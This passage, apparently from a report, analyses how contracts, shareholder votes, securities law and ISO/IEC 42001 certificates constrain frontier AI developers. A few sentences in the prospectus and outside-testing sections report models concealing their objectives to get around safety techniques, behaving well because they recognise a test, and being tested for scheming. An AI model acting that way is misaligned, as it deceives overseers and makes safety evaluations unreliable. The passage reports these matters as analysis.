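The bank's lawyers demand that Tarnbrook provide notice before the model changes, a right to audit, compensation for costly errors and conformity with ISO/IEC 42001 throughout the supply chain. Tarnbrook can promise these things for its own work, but its promises about the model are safe only if the model's developer has made the same promises to Tarnbrook.

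The standard terms of the two largest independent developers are similar on the subjects that business customers ask about most:

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Customer data | May not train models on it | Does not use it to improve services unless the customer explicitly agrees |
| Quality of answers | Customer must evaluate them | Customer is solely responsible for evaluating them |
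| Security | At least reasonable care for confidential information, plus a data processing addendum | Its own Security Measures, which it may update |
| Intellectual property claims | Defends paying customers, with exceptions | Covers claims over API output, with exceptions |

The OpenAI entries come from the company's services agreement and its *Service terms* (2026), which OpenAI updated in November. The promise on intellectual property is valuable because a copyright suit could ruin a small company. It also shows that developers will accept a risk when enough customers worry about it. The security promise constrains the company less because OpenAI writes the measures itself.

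Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* offer very little on the bank's other demands. Anthropic provides its services "as is". Apart from its duty to defend customers, it limits its liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and it excludes lost profits altogether. Anthropic gives 30 days' notice of most changes to its terms and prices, but the Commercial Terms do not require it to give notice when it changes a model.

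Anthropic's Commercial Terms give customers no right to audit the company, so any such right would have to come from the data processing addendum or a negotiated contract. Anthropic, however, can make reasonable requests for information to verify who a customer is and how it uses the service. The terms do not mention any AI standard or test for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic evaluates its models before release, but if Anthropic skipped an evaluation, a customer could not claim a breach of these terms.

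Suppose Tarnbrook pays $5,000 a month for the model, and an update makes the agent lose 400 mortgage appointments, each worth $1,000 to the bank, for a total loss of $400,000. Even if Tarnbrook could prove that the developer was at fault, the cap would limit its claim to $60,000, and the exclusion of lost profits might reduce the claim to nothing. If Tarnbrook has promised the bank full compensation, Tarnbrook pays the rest.

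### Why Tarnbrook signs and the bank negotiates

Tarnbrook accepts Anthropic's terms by starting to use the service. It could ask for changes, but those need both companies' signatures, and its business isn't worth the trouble. If the developer keeps 40% of Tarnbrook's $60,000 a year as profit, it earns $24,000. A special clause that costs $30,000 in lawyers' and engineers' time would turn the customer into a loss. For a bank that pays $6 million a year, the same clause would use up only 1.25% of the profit. (The margin and the cost of the clause are assumptions, but the difference between the two customers would survive quite different figures.)

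Size helps most with terms that a developer can apply to one account, such as how long and where it stores the customer's data and how much it will pay if something goes wrong. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities is different, because the developer trains one model for everyone. If a bank won the right to delay a release until more tests were complete, every other customer would have to wait too. The developer has to weigh such a demand against its whole business, of which $6 million is a tiny part.

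Large customers have won account-level terms, including, for some, zero data retention, under which the developer does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. Events in June 2026 tested that promise.

### The dispute over data retention

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, it required prompts and answers to be retained for at least 30 days on every platform, as it stated on a support page. The requirement overrode existing zero-retention agreements, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Anthropic can do this under a clause in its *Service Specific Terms* on "Covered Models", a label it may apply to any model. The clause allows safety reviews of the customer's data and "supersedes any modified retention commitments". A bank with such an agreement could keep its old terms only by staying with older models.

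The customers objected, and by September Anthropic was dropping its data retention requirement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that companies had found it difficult to use the models with sensitive information. Anthropic's replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, combines automated monitoring with an option to store the data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from the autumn.

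This is the clearest public case of business customers changing a frontier developer's terms, and it took them less than three months. They overcame the coordination problem without organising. A bank barred from sharing certain data cannot use a model that requires sharing it, so Anthropic would lose its business even without a threat. In August, OpenAI had also announced a system for monitoring misuse without retaining prompts, which gave unhappy customers an alternative. In the earlier formula, q was high, and giving way required some engineering work but no delay to a model.

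The episode is less encouraging as a precedent for AI standards. The customers wanted confidentiality, and privacy law and financial regulation were behind many of their objections. They were resisting a safety measure, because Anthropic retained the data to look for misuse. As in GSA's first draft, powerful customers were pushing against a safeguard. Anthropic's new system may avoid the trade-off between confidentiality and safety if the monitoring works as well on data that the customer holds.

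### Cloud hosts as gatekeepers

Many banks use frontier models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. These hosts are among the developers' most important customers, and a developer that lost one would lose access to thousands of buyers. A host could therefore require an AI certificate or particular tests before offering a model. Microsoft's supplier rules come closest to a published example of such a requirement, since they explicitly cover companies that make AI available through cloud platforms.

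In June, a developer instead imposed a condition on customers. Anthropic required customers using Fable 5 or its more restricted relative, Mythos 5, through AWS, Amazon's cloud business, to switch on data sharing with Anthropic. AWS, the largest cloud host, enforced the condition for Anthropic by blocking requests from customers who did not.

InfoQ (2026) reports that three days after the release, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke all users' access to both models, citing a US export control directive. AWS announced the withdrawal the same day, and Fable 5 later returned to sale. No customer contract is publicly known to have caused anything as abrupt. Anthropic's Commercial Terms also allow immediate suspension when the law prohibits a service, and they exclude liability for the customer's losses.

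A developer can usually avoid GSA's clause by leaving the government's data with the host. But if an agency used a Covered Model through AWS on the standard terms, the data-sharing rule would send the agency's data to Anthropic for safety review, and the clause would probably bind Anthropic. If the data stayed in the agency's own cloud, the clause might no longer bind Anthropic.

### Audit and renewal

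Suppose Tarnbrook agrees to let the bank audit it. The bank's auditors can read Tarnbrook's instructions to the model, check the agent's permissions and look for missing interpreters in the logs, but they cannot see how the developer trained or tested the model. A flow-down clause, which would require Tarnbrook to hold the developer to the same terms, would not help much, because Tarnbrook would have to find a developer whose standard terms already matched. Microsoft's suppliers face the same difficulty when they use subcontractors, who must agree in writing to protections at least as strong as those Microsoft requires.

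An audit right also needs a penalty. Under the latest version of Microsoft's programme, the status of a supplier that fails to provide evidence on request may turn Red, which puts its next purchase order at risk. The bank could write something similar into its contract. Microsoft also requires suppliers to report changes in what an AI system does and new information about its safety. But Tarnbrook can report a change to the underlying model only if the developer announces it or Tarnbrook's own tests detect it.

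The bank has another chance to ask for a certificate at renewal. FS-ISAC recommends periodic reassessment, but by then the bank's staff may rely on the agent, and replacing it could take months. Jeannie Pumphrey, a risk manager quoted in *Banks urged to track vendor AI use, before it's too late*, regards contract terms and exit plans as crucial safeguards. The June withdrawal is a good argument for an exit plan, which also improves the bank's bargaining position because a supplier has less reason to ignore a customer that can leave.

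### What stays confidential

Almost everything public about these contracts comes from standard forms, which companies write for customers with little bargaining power. Unusual safety promises are most likely to appear in the terms that banks, cloud hosts and governments negotiate, but the parties usually keep those terms secret. Even a filed contract may reveal little. For example, a copy of OpenAI's agreement published by Carahsoft, a reseller to US public bodies, repeats OpenAI's standard clauses on customer data and responsibility for outputs.

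The absence of AI standards from Anthropic's published terms is therefore evidence of how it treats Tarnbrook, but much weaker evidence of how it treats Amazon. A large bank may already have the right to read a developer's unpublished safety tests, and a rival bank negotiating with the same developer would have no way of knowing.

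## What investors ask of AI companies

Customers and developers usually keep their negotiated contracts secret, but a company that sells shares to the public must disclose its main risks and who controls its shareholder votes. What an investor can demand depends on when it invests. A venture fund can set conditions before it pays, and so can a strategic investor, such as a cloud host that wants a developer's business as well as its shares. A pension fund that already owns shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, can vote at the annual meeting. Someone considering a public offering can read the prospectus and decide not to buy, but cannot negotiate the terms.

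### Before a venture deal

If Tarnbrook sought $3 million from a venture fund, the fund's first questions might have little to do with safety. *AI Company Due Diligence Framework* (2026), from the University of Tennessee's venture arm, UT Ventures, suggests that investors open with a 15-minute call and ask whether the company can give a live demonstration with inputs the investor picks, what its gross margin on AI revenue is, and what its three largest business customers use the product for every day. A live demonstration can expose a product that secretly relies on human workers, but it cannot show how often a booking agent loses a request for an interpreter.

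Some guides cite AI standards, though these tend to come from firms that sell due diligence checks. Jones, in *AI Governance Due Diligence*, bases an investor's review on the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. OpenDD's *AI governance due diligence* advertises a tool that scores companies against both. The tool uses the companies' own disclosures, so Tarnbrook's filed procedure could raise its score. Enterprise DNA, another vendor, says some venture firms now ask for documents aligned with the NIST framework, but not every term sheet has a standard clause on AI governance yet. There is no public record of a deal that collapsed because a company lacked a certificate, or went ahead because it had one. Venture deals are private, so the lack of a record is only weak evidence that certificates never decide them.

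Model contracts are better evidence than guides, because a company is liable for the promises it signs. *Part 1* (2026), a guide for German start-ups by the law firm Orrick, compares the AI warranties in the templates of the American and British venture capital associations. A warranty is a formal promise that a statement about the company is true. If the statement is false, the company must fix the problem or pay.

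In the short American template, the company promises that it uses generative AI in line with its licences and the law, and that it has not used AI to develop important intellectual property in a way that could weaken its ownership of that property. The British template covers all kinds of AI. In it, the company promises that it collected its data lawfully, that its systems do not cause harm or produce inaccurate or biased results, and that it has governance policies and can explain AI decisions to a regulator. As Orrick describes them, neither template mentions the NIST AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001, though the British one refers to the EU AI Act.

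A company that relies on a language model cannot safely promise accurate results. Orrick's *Part 2* (2026) advises founders to avoid promises they cannot keep, and suggests that their time may be better spent disclosing known problems than arguing over the wording. Tarnbrook would therefore give the fund a list of the model's known faults. The fund would pay less for its stake or ask for a bigger one, and the model's developer would never learn of the negotiation.

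Venture investors may come to ask more of AI companies. Project Liberty Institute's *Pioneering VC Survey* (2026) reports that 73% of the 56 venture investors surveyed think companies with more responsible data and AI practices are more likely to succeed financially. The organisers promote responsible investment and sent the survey to their own networks, so the figure probably overstates interest among venture funds in general. It also measures what investors believe about financial success rather than what they require of companies.

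More than 100 venture funds and other technology firms have signed voluntary commitments that include testing products for safety, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Venture Coalition Commitments Encourage Responsible AI Development in Absence of Regulatory Guidance*. Signing is weak evidence of how a fund will act when a rival offers money to the same start-up and asks fewer questions.

### What Norway's fund expects

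Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, across nearly 9,000 companies, according to Cyprus Mail's *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway's wealth fund says* (2024). In August 2023 it issued guidance on AI to those companies. The fund expects boards to oversee AI policies and have enough expertise to do so, according to Tangen and Smith Ihenacho's *Responsible artificial intelligence*. It also expects companies to be able to explain how they trained and tested their systems, and to give auditors or regulators the information to verify them.

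The fund also wants AI systems and risk processes "independently verified and regularly audited over time". This would be the third degree of reach, an independent check, but the documents the fund names, the OECD's AI principles and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, are too general for an auditor to test a product against. The fund does not name the NIST AI RMF, which was already out, or ISO/IEC 42001, which came out that December. A year later, Carine Smith Ihenacho, the fund's governance chief, told Reuters that companies generally still needed to do more.

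A fund this diversified has a reason to want precautions that a developer would skip. The safeguard in the earlier example costs a developer $270 million a year and prevents $500 million of expected damage, nearly all of it to other people. A shareholder with 1.5% of the developer bears about $4 million of the cost. If the damage would have fallen on other listed companies, and the shareholder owns 1.5% of those too, it avoids $7.5 million of expected losses. It gains overall if more than 54% of the damage would have fallen on companies it owns. Founders with most of their wealth in the developer would lose money on the same safeguard. In theory, then, large diversified investors are the best candidates to demand protection against catastrophes, which insurers mostly avoid covering and customers rarely consider.

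### Votes at the largest technology companies

To act on that interest, a fund needs votes. Shareholders of US companies can put proposals on the annual ballot, most of which ask the board for a report. Boards can usually decline even a proposal that passes, and AI proposals fall far short of a majority. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on voting, reports that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. Mishra's *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* (2026) finds that support across the US market averaged 7.8% in the first half of 2026.

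The Alphabet results below come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), a data vendor's analysis of the company's filings. The Amazon and Meta results come from Glass Lewis. The Microsoft figure comes from *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) by Investor Advocates for Social Justice, a group campaigning for the proposal.

| Company | What the proposal asked for | Support in 2025 | Support in 2026 |
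|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Report on oversight of the data used to train AI | 12.3% | 12.2% |
| Alphabet | Report on AI-generated misinformation | Not on the ballot | 9.3% |
| Alphabet | AI oversight written into the audit committee's charter | Not on the ballot | 3.7% |
| Amazon | Report on how AI and data centres affect its climate targets | 20.1% | 18.4% |
| Meta | Report on the risks of improper data use in AI | 9.9% | 10.2% |
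| Microsoft | Report on whether its checks stop customers from using AI and cloud services to abuse human rights | Over 26% | Vote on 8 December |

Most of these proposals ask for information, and none asks a company to follow a published AI standard. Glass Lewis thinks shareholders will override a board only when the proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible remedy. A proposal to require ISO/IEC 42001 certification would probably fail that test at a company whose AI management had not yet obviously failed.

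Alphabet's insiders could have decided the shareholder votes alone. Their Class B shares make up 6.9% of the company's shares but carry ten votes each, which gives them 58.9% of the voting power. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates that, if every Class B vote went against the AI proposals, the request about training data won 37.6% of the other votes and the request about misinformation won 28.6%. The insiders' control explains the size of the defeats, but the AI proposals would have lost without it.

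Nolan (2026), in *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*, reported that Norway's fund had announced it would vote against Alphabet's management at the same meeting. The fund supported a proposal for a report on the risks of government use of the company's cloud and AI services. More than 40 other investors, who together managed $1.15 trillion, also backed the proposal, but they held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet shares, or 0.05% of the company. The proposal received 6% of the vote. If the Norwegian fund owned 1.5% of Alphabet's ordinary voting shares, in line with its average stake, it had about 0.6% of the votes.

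Shareholders' right to make proposals rests partly on a federal rule, which the SEC, the US securities regulator, has been enforcing less actively. Until late 2025, SEC staff reviewed companies' requests to leave proposals off the ballot. Amazon sought to exclude twelve proposals in 2025, and four of them still went to a vote. In 2026, without the review, it sought to exclude seven, and none went to a vote. Microsoft has agreed to preserve the right through 2027 even though the SEC is moving to give up its oversight (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*).

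Mishra thinks the change led more shareholders to negotiate in private, so vote counts may understate what they achieve. But Mishra also suggests that companies have become less willing to negotiate, because they expect social and environmental proposals to get little support.

### What followed the votes

Shareholder pressure may have led Alphabet to create a Risk and Compliance Committee on its board in October 2025, but the evidence is not convincing. The committee met once that year, and Alphabet later cited it as a reason to reject the shareholder proposal about the audit committee. Alphabet created it eight months before the vote and had many other legal risks to oversee, so the proposal may have had nothing to do with the decision.

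It is harder to tell how much investors influenced Microsoft's reviews of how the Israeli military used its products. According to Investor Advocates for Social Justice, the first review found no misuse. Microsoft ordered the second only after press reports, and that review found that the military had stored mass surveillance data in Microsoft's cloud. The company published a summary in June 2026, after the shareholders' proposal had won more than a quarter of the votes. Press coverage most likely prompted the second review, though the vote may have added pressure to publish. The campaigners were unimpressed with the summary and have filed the proposal again. Their group has slightly fewer members than last year, but its combined holdings have risen from $80 million to more than $300 million.

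### What Anthropic's prospectus tells investors

Anthropic published the prospectus for its share offering on 26 October 2026. About 69,800 of the document's 240,000 words deal with risk, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026).

The prospectus warns that safety tests may become less reliable. Nolan reports that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that the company's ability to measure how well the models follow its intentions "may decline as a result". The models also do a growing share of Anthropic's research, including its safety research. This is a problem for any standard that relies on testing, because a developer could run every required test honestly and still certify a model that behaved well only because it recognised the test.

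The warning that delayed releases could hurt Anthropic's competitive position accompanies a business plan that depends on speed. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the plan is to use AI to improve AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Mowshowitz also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic accepts evaluators embedded in the company but will not slow down unless the whole industry does. Embedded evaluators would provide some independent scrutiny, which could be more thorough than certification, but there is no public sign that investors asked for them.

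Nolan calls the risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company seeking to go public, while Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. Nolan is comparing the filing with those of other companies, few of which tell investors that their products could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Mowshowitz is comparing it with the statements of Anthropic's executives, who have said as much, often more bluntly, for years.

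The warning about delays could also help safety slightly, because investors who bought shares after reading it will find it harder to complain if Anthropic later holds back a model for more testing.

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) mentions the company's legal form, which obliges it to weigh a public benefit against profit, and a trust that helps choose the board, but it cites no external AI standard. It also carries the usual notice that the SEC has not judged the document's accuracy. A passing reference to ISO/IEC 42001 deeper in the filing would give investors little protection unless Anthropic promised to keep following the standard.

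### Who controls Anthropic's votes

| Share class | Main holders | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | Investors in the public offering, among others | One vote per share |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| F | A company set up by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of all votes on general matters |
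| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Generally elects and removes a majority of the directors |

If a pension fund proposed that Anthropic have its release tests certified by an outside body, and every shareholder except the co-founders voted for it, the proposal would get 49.9% of the vote and fail. The co-founders' votes also decide who fills the board seats that the trust does not control, so public investors cannot elect a director the co-founders oppose. Strategic partners have even less say because their shares carry no ordinary votes. A cloud host with Class N shares could still press Anthropic, but only through its hosting contract.

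The trust could get Anthropic to adopt a standard by electing directors who favour one. The company looks for trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They have no financial stake in Anthropic, so a standard adopted this way would not be evidence of pressure from investors. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust would act as a safety body, and points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

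This structure also protects Anthropic from impatient shareholders. If a hedge fund wanted Anthropic to start selling a model before testing was complete, it would face the same 50.1%. The company's caution therefore depends heavily on seven people.

### Leverage when money is plentiful

Shareholders who cannot win a vote can still refuse to invest, but Anthropic has little immediate need for money from any one of them. By Mowshowitz's count, it has raised $141 billion and has $131 billion on hand. (The $112.4 billion given earlier is cash only, so Mowshowitz may be including other investments.) A fund that had offered $1 billion on condition that Anthropic adopt a testing standard would have supplied less than 1% of the money raised, and Anthropic could probably have replaced it with a fund that set no conditions. The business also generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026.

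Anthropic may need investors more in the future. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times what it has on hand. Revenue could cover much of that, but if growth slowed, the company would have to raise money again from investors with more bargaining power.

When a shareholder sells, the buyer pays the seller, so the company loses no money. The sale hurts the company only if it lowers the share price. If the price were 5% lower when Anthropic next raised $50 billion, it would have to issue about 5% more new shares, and the founders and staff would own slightly less of the company. Even that effect would require many investors to care about the same standard at the same time, and buyers who did not care to stay away.

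Investors can pressure Tarnbrook far more easily. If one fund supplies the company's entire $3 million, the fund can insist on a certificate as a condition of the deal, though it might prefer the company to spend the money on sales.

### Liability for false safety claims

Securities law gives investors more leverage than their votes do. Investors who buy in a US public offering can sue over a materially false statement in the registration statement, and the company can be liable even if nobody meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care, so they have reason to check a safety claim before it goes into the filing. If a developer wrote there that it tested every model for a particular danger before release, but it had skipped one of the models, shareholders who lost money as a result might have a case.

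Companies take the threat of lawsuits seriously. Chakravorti notes Anthropic's warning that its own public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Okemwa (2026) reports in *Shareholders say Microsoft's AI story doesn't match reality as Azure's growth plateaus* that investors have already sued Microsoft over commercial claims about its Copilot assistant and its partnership with OpenAI. The suit shows that investors will sue over AI, but not that they can enforce a promise about safety.

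This pressure comes from the law, since a statute creates the liability and courts impose it. It is therefore not evidence that investors make standards bind without a law. The liability also requires developers to be honest with investors but does not require them to take care. A developer that truthfully admits to following no AI standard has made no false statement, and one that fears lawsuits may promise less.

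The law also protects shareholders rather than the people AI might harm. Chakravorti argues that Anthropic's prospectus covers the losses AI could cause its investors but omits most of the harm the company's products could do to everyone else, and proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" to cover that harm. Delaware law already requires Anthropic to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects, but its disclosures so far describe its efforts rather than the results.

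Disclosure law can give a voluntary standard some legal effect once a company mentions it. A developer could face a lawsuit if it falsely claimed in its prospectus to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. If the certificate covered one minor product and the prospectus said so, investors would have little basis for a claim.

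## Which companies hold AI certificates and what the certificates cover

A list of companies with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates is of little use without the scope of each certificate, which may cover only one minor product. There is also no official worldwide count. ISO's annual survey of certificates covered 16 standards in 2024 but not ISO/IEC 42001, according to a summary by Global STD (2025). NovelVista, a training company, puts the total at about 350 organisations by mid-2026, and *The Certificate You Did Not List*, an essay by the AI consultant Tarry Singh, gives more than 350 by April. Both repeat other people's tallies, which can miss companies that never announced a certificate. Even ten times that number would be far below the 96,709 certificates that the ISO survey counted for ISO/IEC 27001, the equivalent standard for information security.

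### Who holds a certificate

Cloud hosts obtained certificates early. CQC, a Chinese certifier, certified Alibaba Cloud three months before AWS announced its own certificate (CQC, 2024). Google announced its certificate in December 2024 (Manfra, 2024), and Anthropic followed in January 2025 as one of the first frontier developers to be certified (Anthropic, 2025). The table gives announcement dates, which can be later than the dates on the certificates.

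| Company | Announced | Certifier | Published scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | September 2024 (issued in August) | China Quality Certification Centre | AI management system, with no list of products |
| AWS | November 2024 | Schellman | Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe |
| Google | December 2024 | Not named | Google Cloud Platform, Workspace and the Gemini app |
| Anthropic | January 2025 | Schellman | AI management system, with no list of products |
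| Microsoft | March 2025 (Copilot) | Mastermind | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat; separately, Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot |
| OpenAI | No date given | Not named | Consumer and business AI products and models |
| IBM | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Granite language models |
| Meta | No certificate disclosed | | |
| xAI | No certificate disclosed | | |
| Mistral | No certificate disclosed | | |
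| ServiceNow | December 2025 | Unconfirmed | ServiceNow AI, including agents that use other companies' models |
| Auditdata | April 2026 (date of decision) | Unconfirmed | Use of AI in software development, consulting and internal work |
| Oracle | May 2026 | Schellman | Cloud and software services |
| Suprema | July 2026 | Unconfirmed | AI for fingerprint and face recognition |
| HONOR | Unconfirmed | DNV | Five applications on its own operating system |

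The evidence that Mistral, xAI and Meta lack AI certificates varies in quality. Mistral's help page, *Do you have SOC2 or ISO27001 certification*, lists only security and privacy frameworks. xAI's entry in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* (2026) shows a questionnaire that the company filled in itself. The evidence for Meta is weaker, because it comes from a third-party tracker, TrustAtlas' *Procurement Pack*, which records no disclosed certificate but can miss some. Any of the three could hold a certificate without advertising it, but that would waste most of the certificate's commercial value. Alibaba is the only large Chinese developer of language models in the table, so the table is weak evidence about Chinese developers in general.

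The pattern fits the earlier prediction that certificates would become common among developers, although Meta, xAI and Mistral do not have one. Meta has less to gain from a certificate because many companies download its open-weight models without signing a negotiated contract. That does not explain the absence of certificates at xAI and Mistral, since both sell to businesses.

Schellman certified several companies in the table, including a frontier developer (Anthropic), two cloud hosts (AWS and Oracle) and an application company (Intercom). Sharing a certifier may make the audits more consistent, but if Schellman misunderstands how to audit AI, the same mistake could affect the whole supply chain. AWS, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft announced their first certificates before ISO published its rules for AI certifiers in July 2025, so their auditors had only the general rules for certifying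 management systems. Follow-up audits may have applied the new rules.

### How far the scopes reach

OpenAI has the broadest published scope of the three certified frontier developers. According to OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page, its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers its models as well as its products, in its roles as "AI producer and AI provider". A careful buyer would still ask for the certificate, because OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a product-by-product table from July, has no column for ISO/IEC 42001, and the text of OpenAI's *Trust Portal* names four other ISO certifications. The omissions may be oversights, since CEPA, a policy think tank, counted OpenAI among the certificate holders in August 2026.

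Google defines the scope of its certificate by product. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page mentions the Gemini app but not Google DeepMind, the unit that trains the Gemini models. An auditor of the app might have asked what DeepMind's tests found, but the list of products does not show whether this happened.

Patil notes in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* that the AWS certificate includes Bedrock. AWS uses Bedrock to offer models from Anthropic and other developers. A bank that uses an Anthropic model through Bedrock can therefore collect two certificates, one for how AWS manages the service and one for how Anthropic manages its AI.

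Neither certificate covers the bank. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* says customers can use its Copilot certificate in their own assessment but must hire an assessor for their own controls. AWS also leaves customers to define their scope and prove that they conform. If Tarnbrook built its booking agent on Bedrock, it could give its auditor documents from AWS, but the auditor would still want to know what Tarnbrook does when the model changes.

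The scope of some certificates is easy to misread. The Danish software company Auditdata has a certificate for using AI to support software development, provide consulting and run internal processes (Auditdata, 2026). A customer that bought its software with an AI feature would have to ask whether the auditor had looked at that feature. DNV certified five applications with AI functions made by the device company HONOR, a narrower but much clearer scope.

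### What the auditor examines

The annex to ISO/IEC 42001 contains 38 controls in nine categories, according to *ISO/IEC 42001*, a support page from 365agents, which sells voice agents. The categories include AI policies, the resources and data a system uses, its effects on people, its lifecycle, and relations with suppliers and customers.

An auditor would not tell Tarnbrook how many lost appointments are too many. Google Cloud points out that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Suprema, which makes fingerprint and face scanners, is unusually frank about this. It states that its certificate is not a performance certification for individual devices, according to ID Tech Wire's *Suprema earns ISO/IEC 42001 AI governance certification for biometric access control* (2026). A scanner that often failed to recognise people with darker skin could therefore come from a certified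 company, provided that the company had assessed the problem and accepted the risk. (Suprema has no reported problem of this kind.)

Certifiers face some liability for bad work. ISO (2025) requires them to have insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to their clients' revenue. A firm that certifies Anthropic and AWS may need a lot of cover, and its insurer has some reason to care how well it audits. But this insurance covers damage from a client's failure to conform to the standard during certification. ISO expressly distinguishes this from product liability, so the requirement does not protect a hospital whose certified AI booking agent simply works badly.

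The ISO rules also allow a certifier to use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as one part of a separate product certification scheme, which could add tests of the model itself. None of the companies in the table has announced a product certificate of this kind for a frontier model.

### Comparison with a frontier safety framework

A frontier safety framework is a developer's own published policy for testing its models and controlling catastrophic risks. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one. The framework from xAI (2025) is a useful comparison because it contains numerical limits and mentions ISO/IEC 42001, though only as one of several references that xAI evaluates in annual reviews.

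| Subject | ISO/IEC 42001 | xAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Company chooses how to assess its risks | Benchmarks for practical virology, weapons-related knowledge, laboratory protocols and hacking |
| Thresholds | Company sets its own | Model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries, and is dishonest in fewer than half the cases on an honesty benchmark |
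| Security of model weights | No measure specific to weights | Encryption, access controls and monitoring, meant to stop a motivated thief without a government's backing |
| Conditions for release | Company's own approval process | The two thresholds above |
| Outside check | Independent certifier audits the management system | xAI may give outside testers or government agencies unredacted information |

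xAI's framework is more specific about the model, while the ISO standard has the stronger outside check. Specific limits can still be lax. At an answer rate just under 1 in 20, someone who sent 200 restricted questions could expect nearly ten answers, if the questions resembled those in xAI's test. A model that was dishonest in 49% of the honesty test would also pass. For cyberattacks, xAI had no numerical limit at all. It relied on training its models to refuse, because outside assessors had found their hacking skills below those of a human professional. That was in December 2025, and the leading models have become much better at hacking since then.

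If xAI adopted its 1-in-20 limit as a risk criterion under ISO/IEC 42001 and sought certification, an auditor could check whether staff ran the test before every release and held back any model that failed. But the auditor would have little basis for objecting that the limit was too lenient.

Anthropic describes its certificate as building on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's frontier safety framework. The auditor may therefore have checked compliance with that policy, but Anthropic does not say so in its announcement. If the auditor did, the certificate is worth considerably more than the standard's text alone would suggest.

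Developers also let outsiders test the models directly. In a report published through the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI describes working with the US and UK AI Safety Institutes and two independent testing organisations, METR and Apollo. Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 model for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, and METR tested how well o1 could act autonomously and do AI research. This work is separate from any ISO audit. A buyer worried about catastrophic misuse would learn more from the test results than from the certificate, although OpenAI publishes outsiders' findings only "where possible and relevant".

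### Whether certification changed a developer's practice

No public document identifies a test, a threshold or a release decision that a frontier developer changed because of ISO/IEC 42001. Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, three months before the standard came out, so certification cannot have caused it. Microsoft describes its certificate as building on existing work. Google's Manfra comes closest to reporting a change, but does not name a process that the company altered. Manfra calls certification a "significant undertaking" as Google continued to align its processes with industry standards.

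Follow-up audits have not revealed any changes either. Patil reports that AWS completed its first follow-up audit in November 2025 with no findings. AWS may have an excellent management system, or the requirements may be easy for a company of its size to meet. A list of problems that the auditor found and AWS fixed would be better evidence that certification matters.

Such lists may exist, since companies often correct faults between a first review and the final audit and have little reason to publicise them. Microsoft gives customers access to its audit report, so a large buyer could look for corrections there. But developers are usually quick to announce safety improvements, and none has credited one to the certificate. This is moderate evidence that certification mostly recorded what they already did.

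Smaller companies may have changed more, because a company without a safety team probably gets more from a ready-made list of controls than Anthropic does. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, which makes AI video software, told CEPA that standards gave it "structure around AI-specific risk management, data security, and privacy", but he did not say what Synthesia did differently as a result.

### Do companies certify because of the EU AI Act?

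Some announcements suggest that companies seek certification in anticipation of the EU AI Act as well as because customers ask for it. Manfra mentions the Act as background to Google's certificate, and Snowflake, a data company, says certification helps it comply with such laws. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, instead says customers and auditors are demanding proof. Anthropic's announcement mentions its partners and the public but not the Act.

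These are marketing statements. A customer's demand can itself come from the law, for example when a bank's examiner asks about its suppliers. Singh argues that large buyers ask for certificates because their lawyers want to pass on the buyers' duties under the Act to suppliers.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is weak legal protection because it creates no presumption that a company complies with the EU AI Act. In July 2026 the European standards bodies published a quality management standard for providers of high-risk systems, the first standard written to help companies comply with the Act. According to CEPA, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the relevant parts of the Act once the European Commission formally recognises the standard. A company that cared only about the Act therefore had good reason to wait for the European standard, unless it wanted to start the paperwork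 early.

Mistral is weak evidence against the explanation that companies get certified to prepare for European law. It is based in Paris, so it has at least as much reason to prepare as its American rivals, but it has not announced a certificate. The evidence is weak because a single company can have many reasons for waiting.

### What the EU's delay can show

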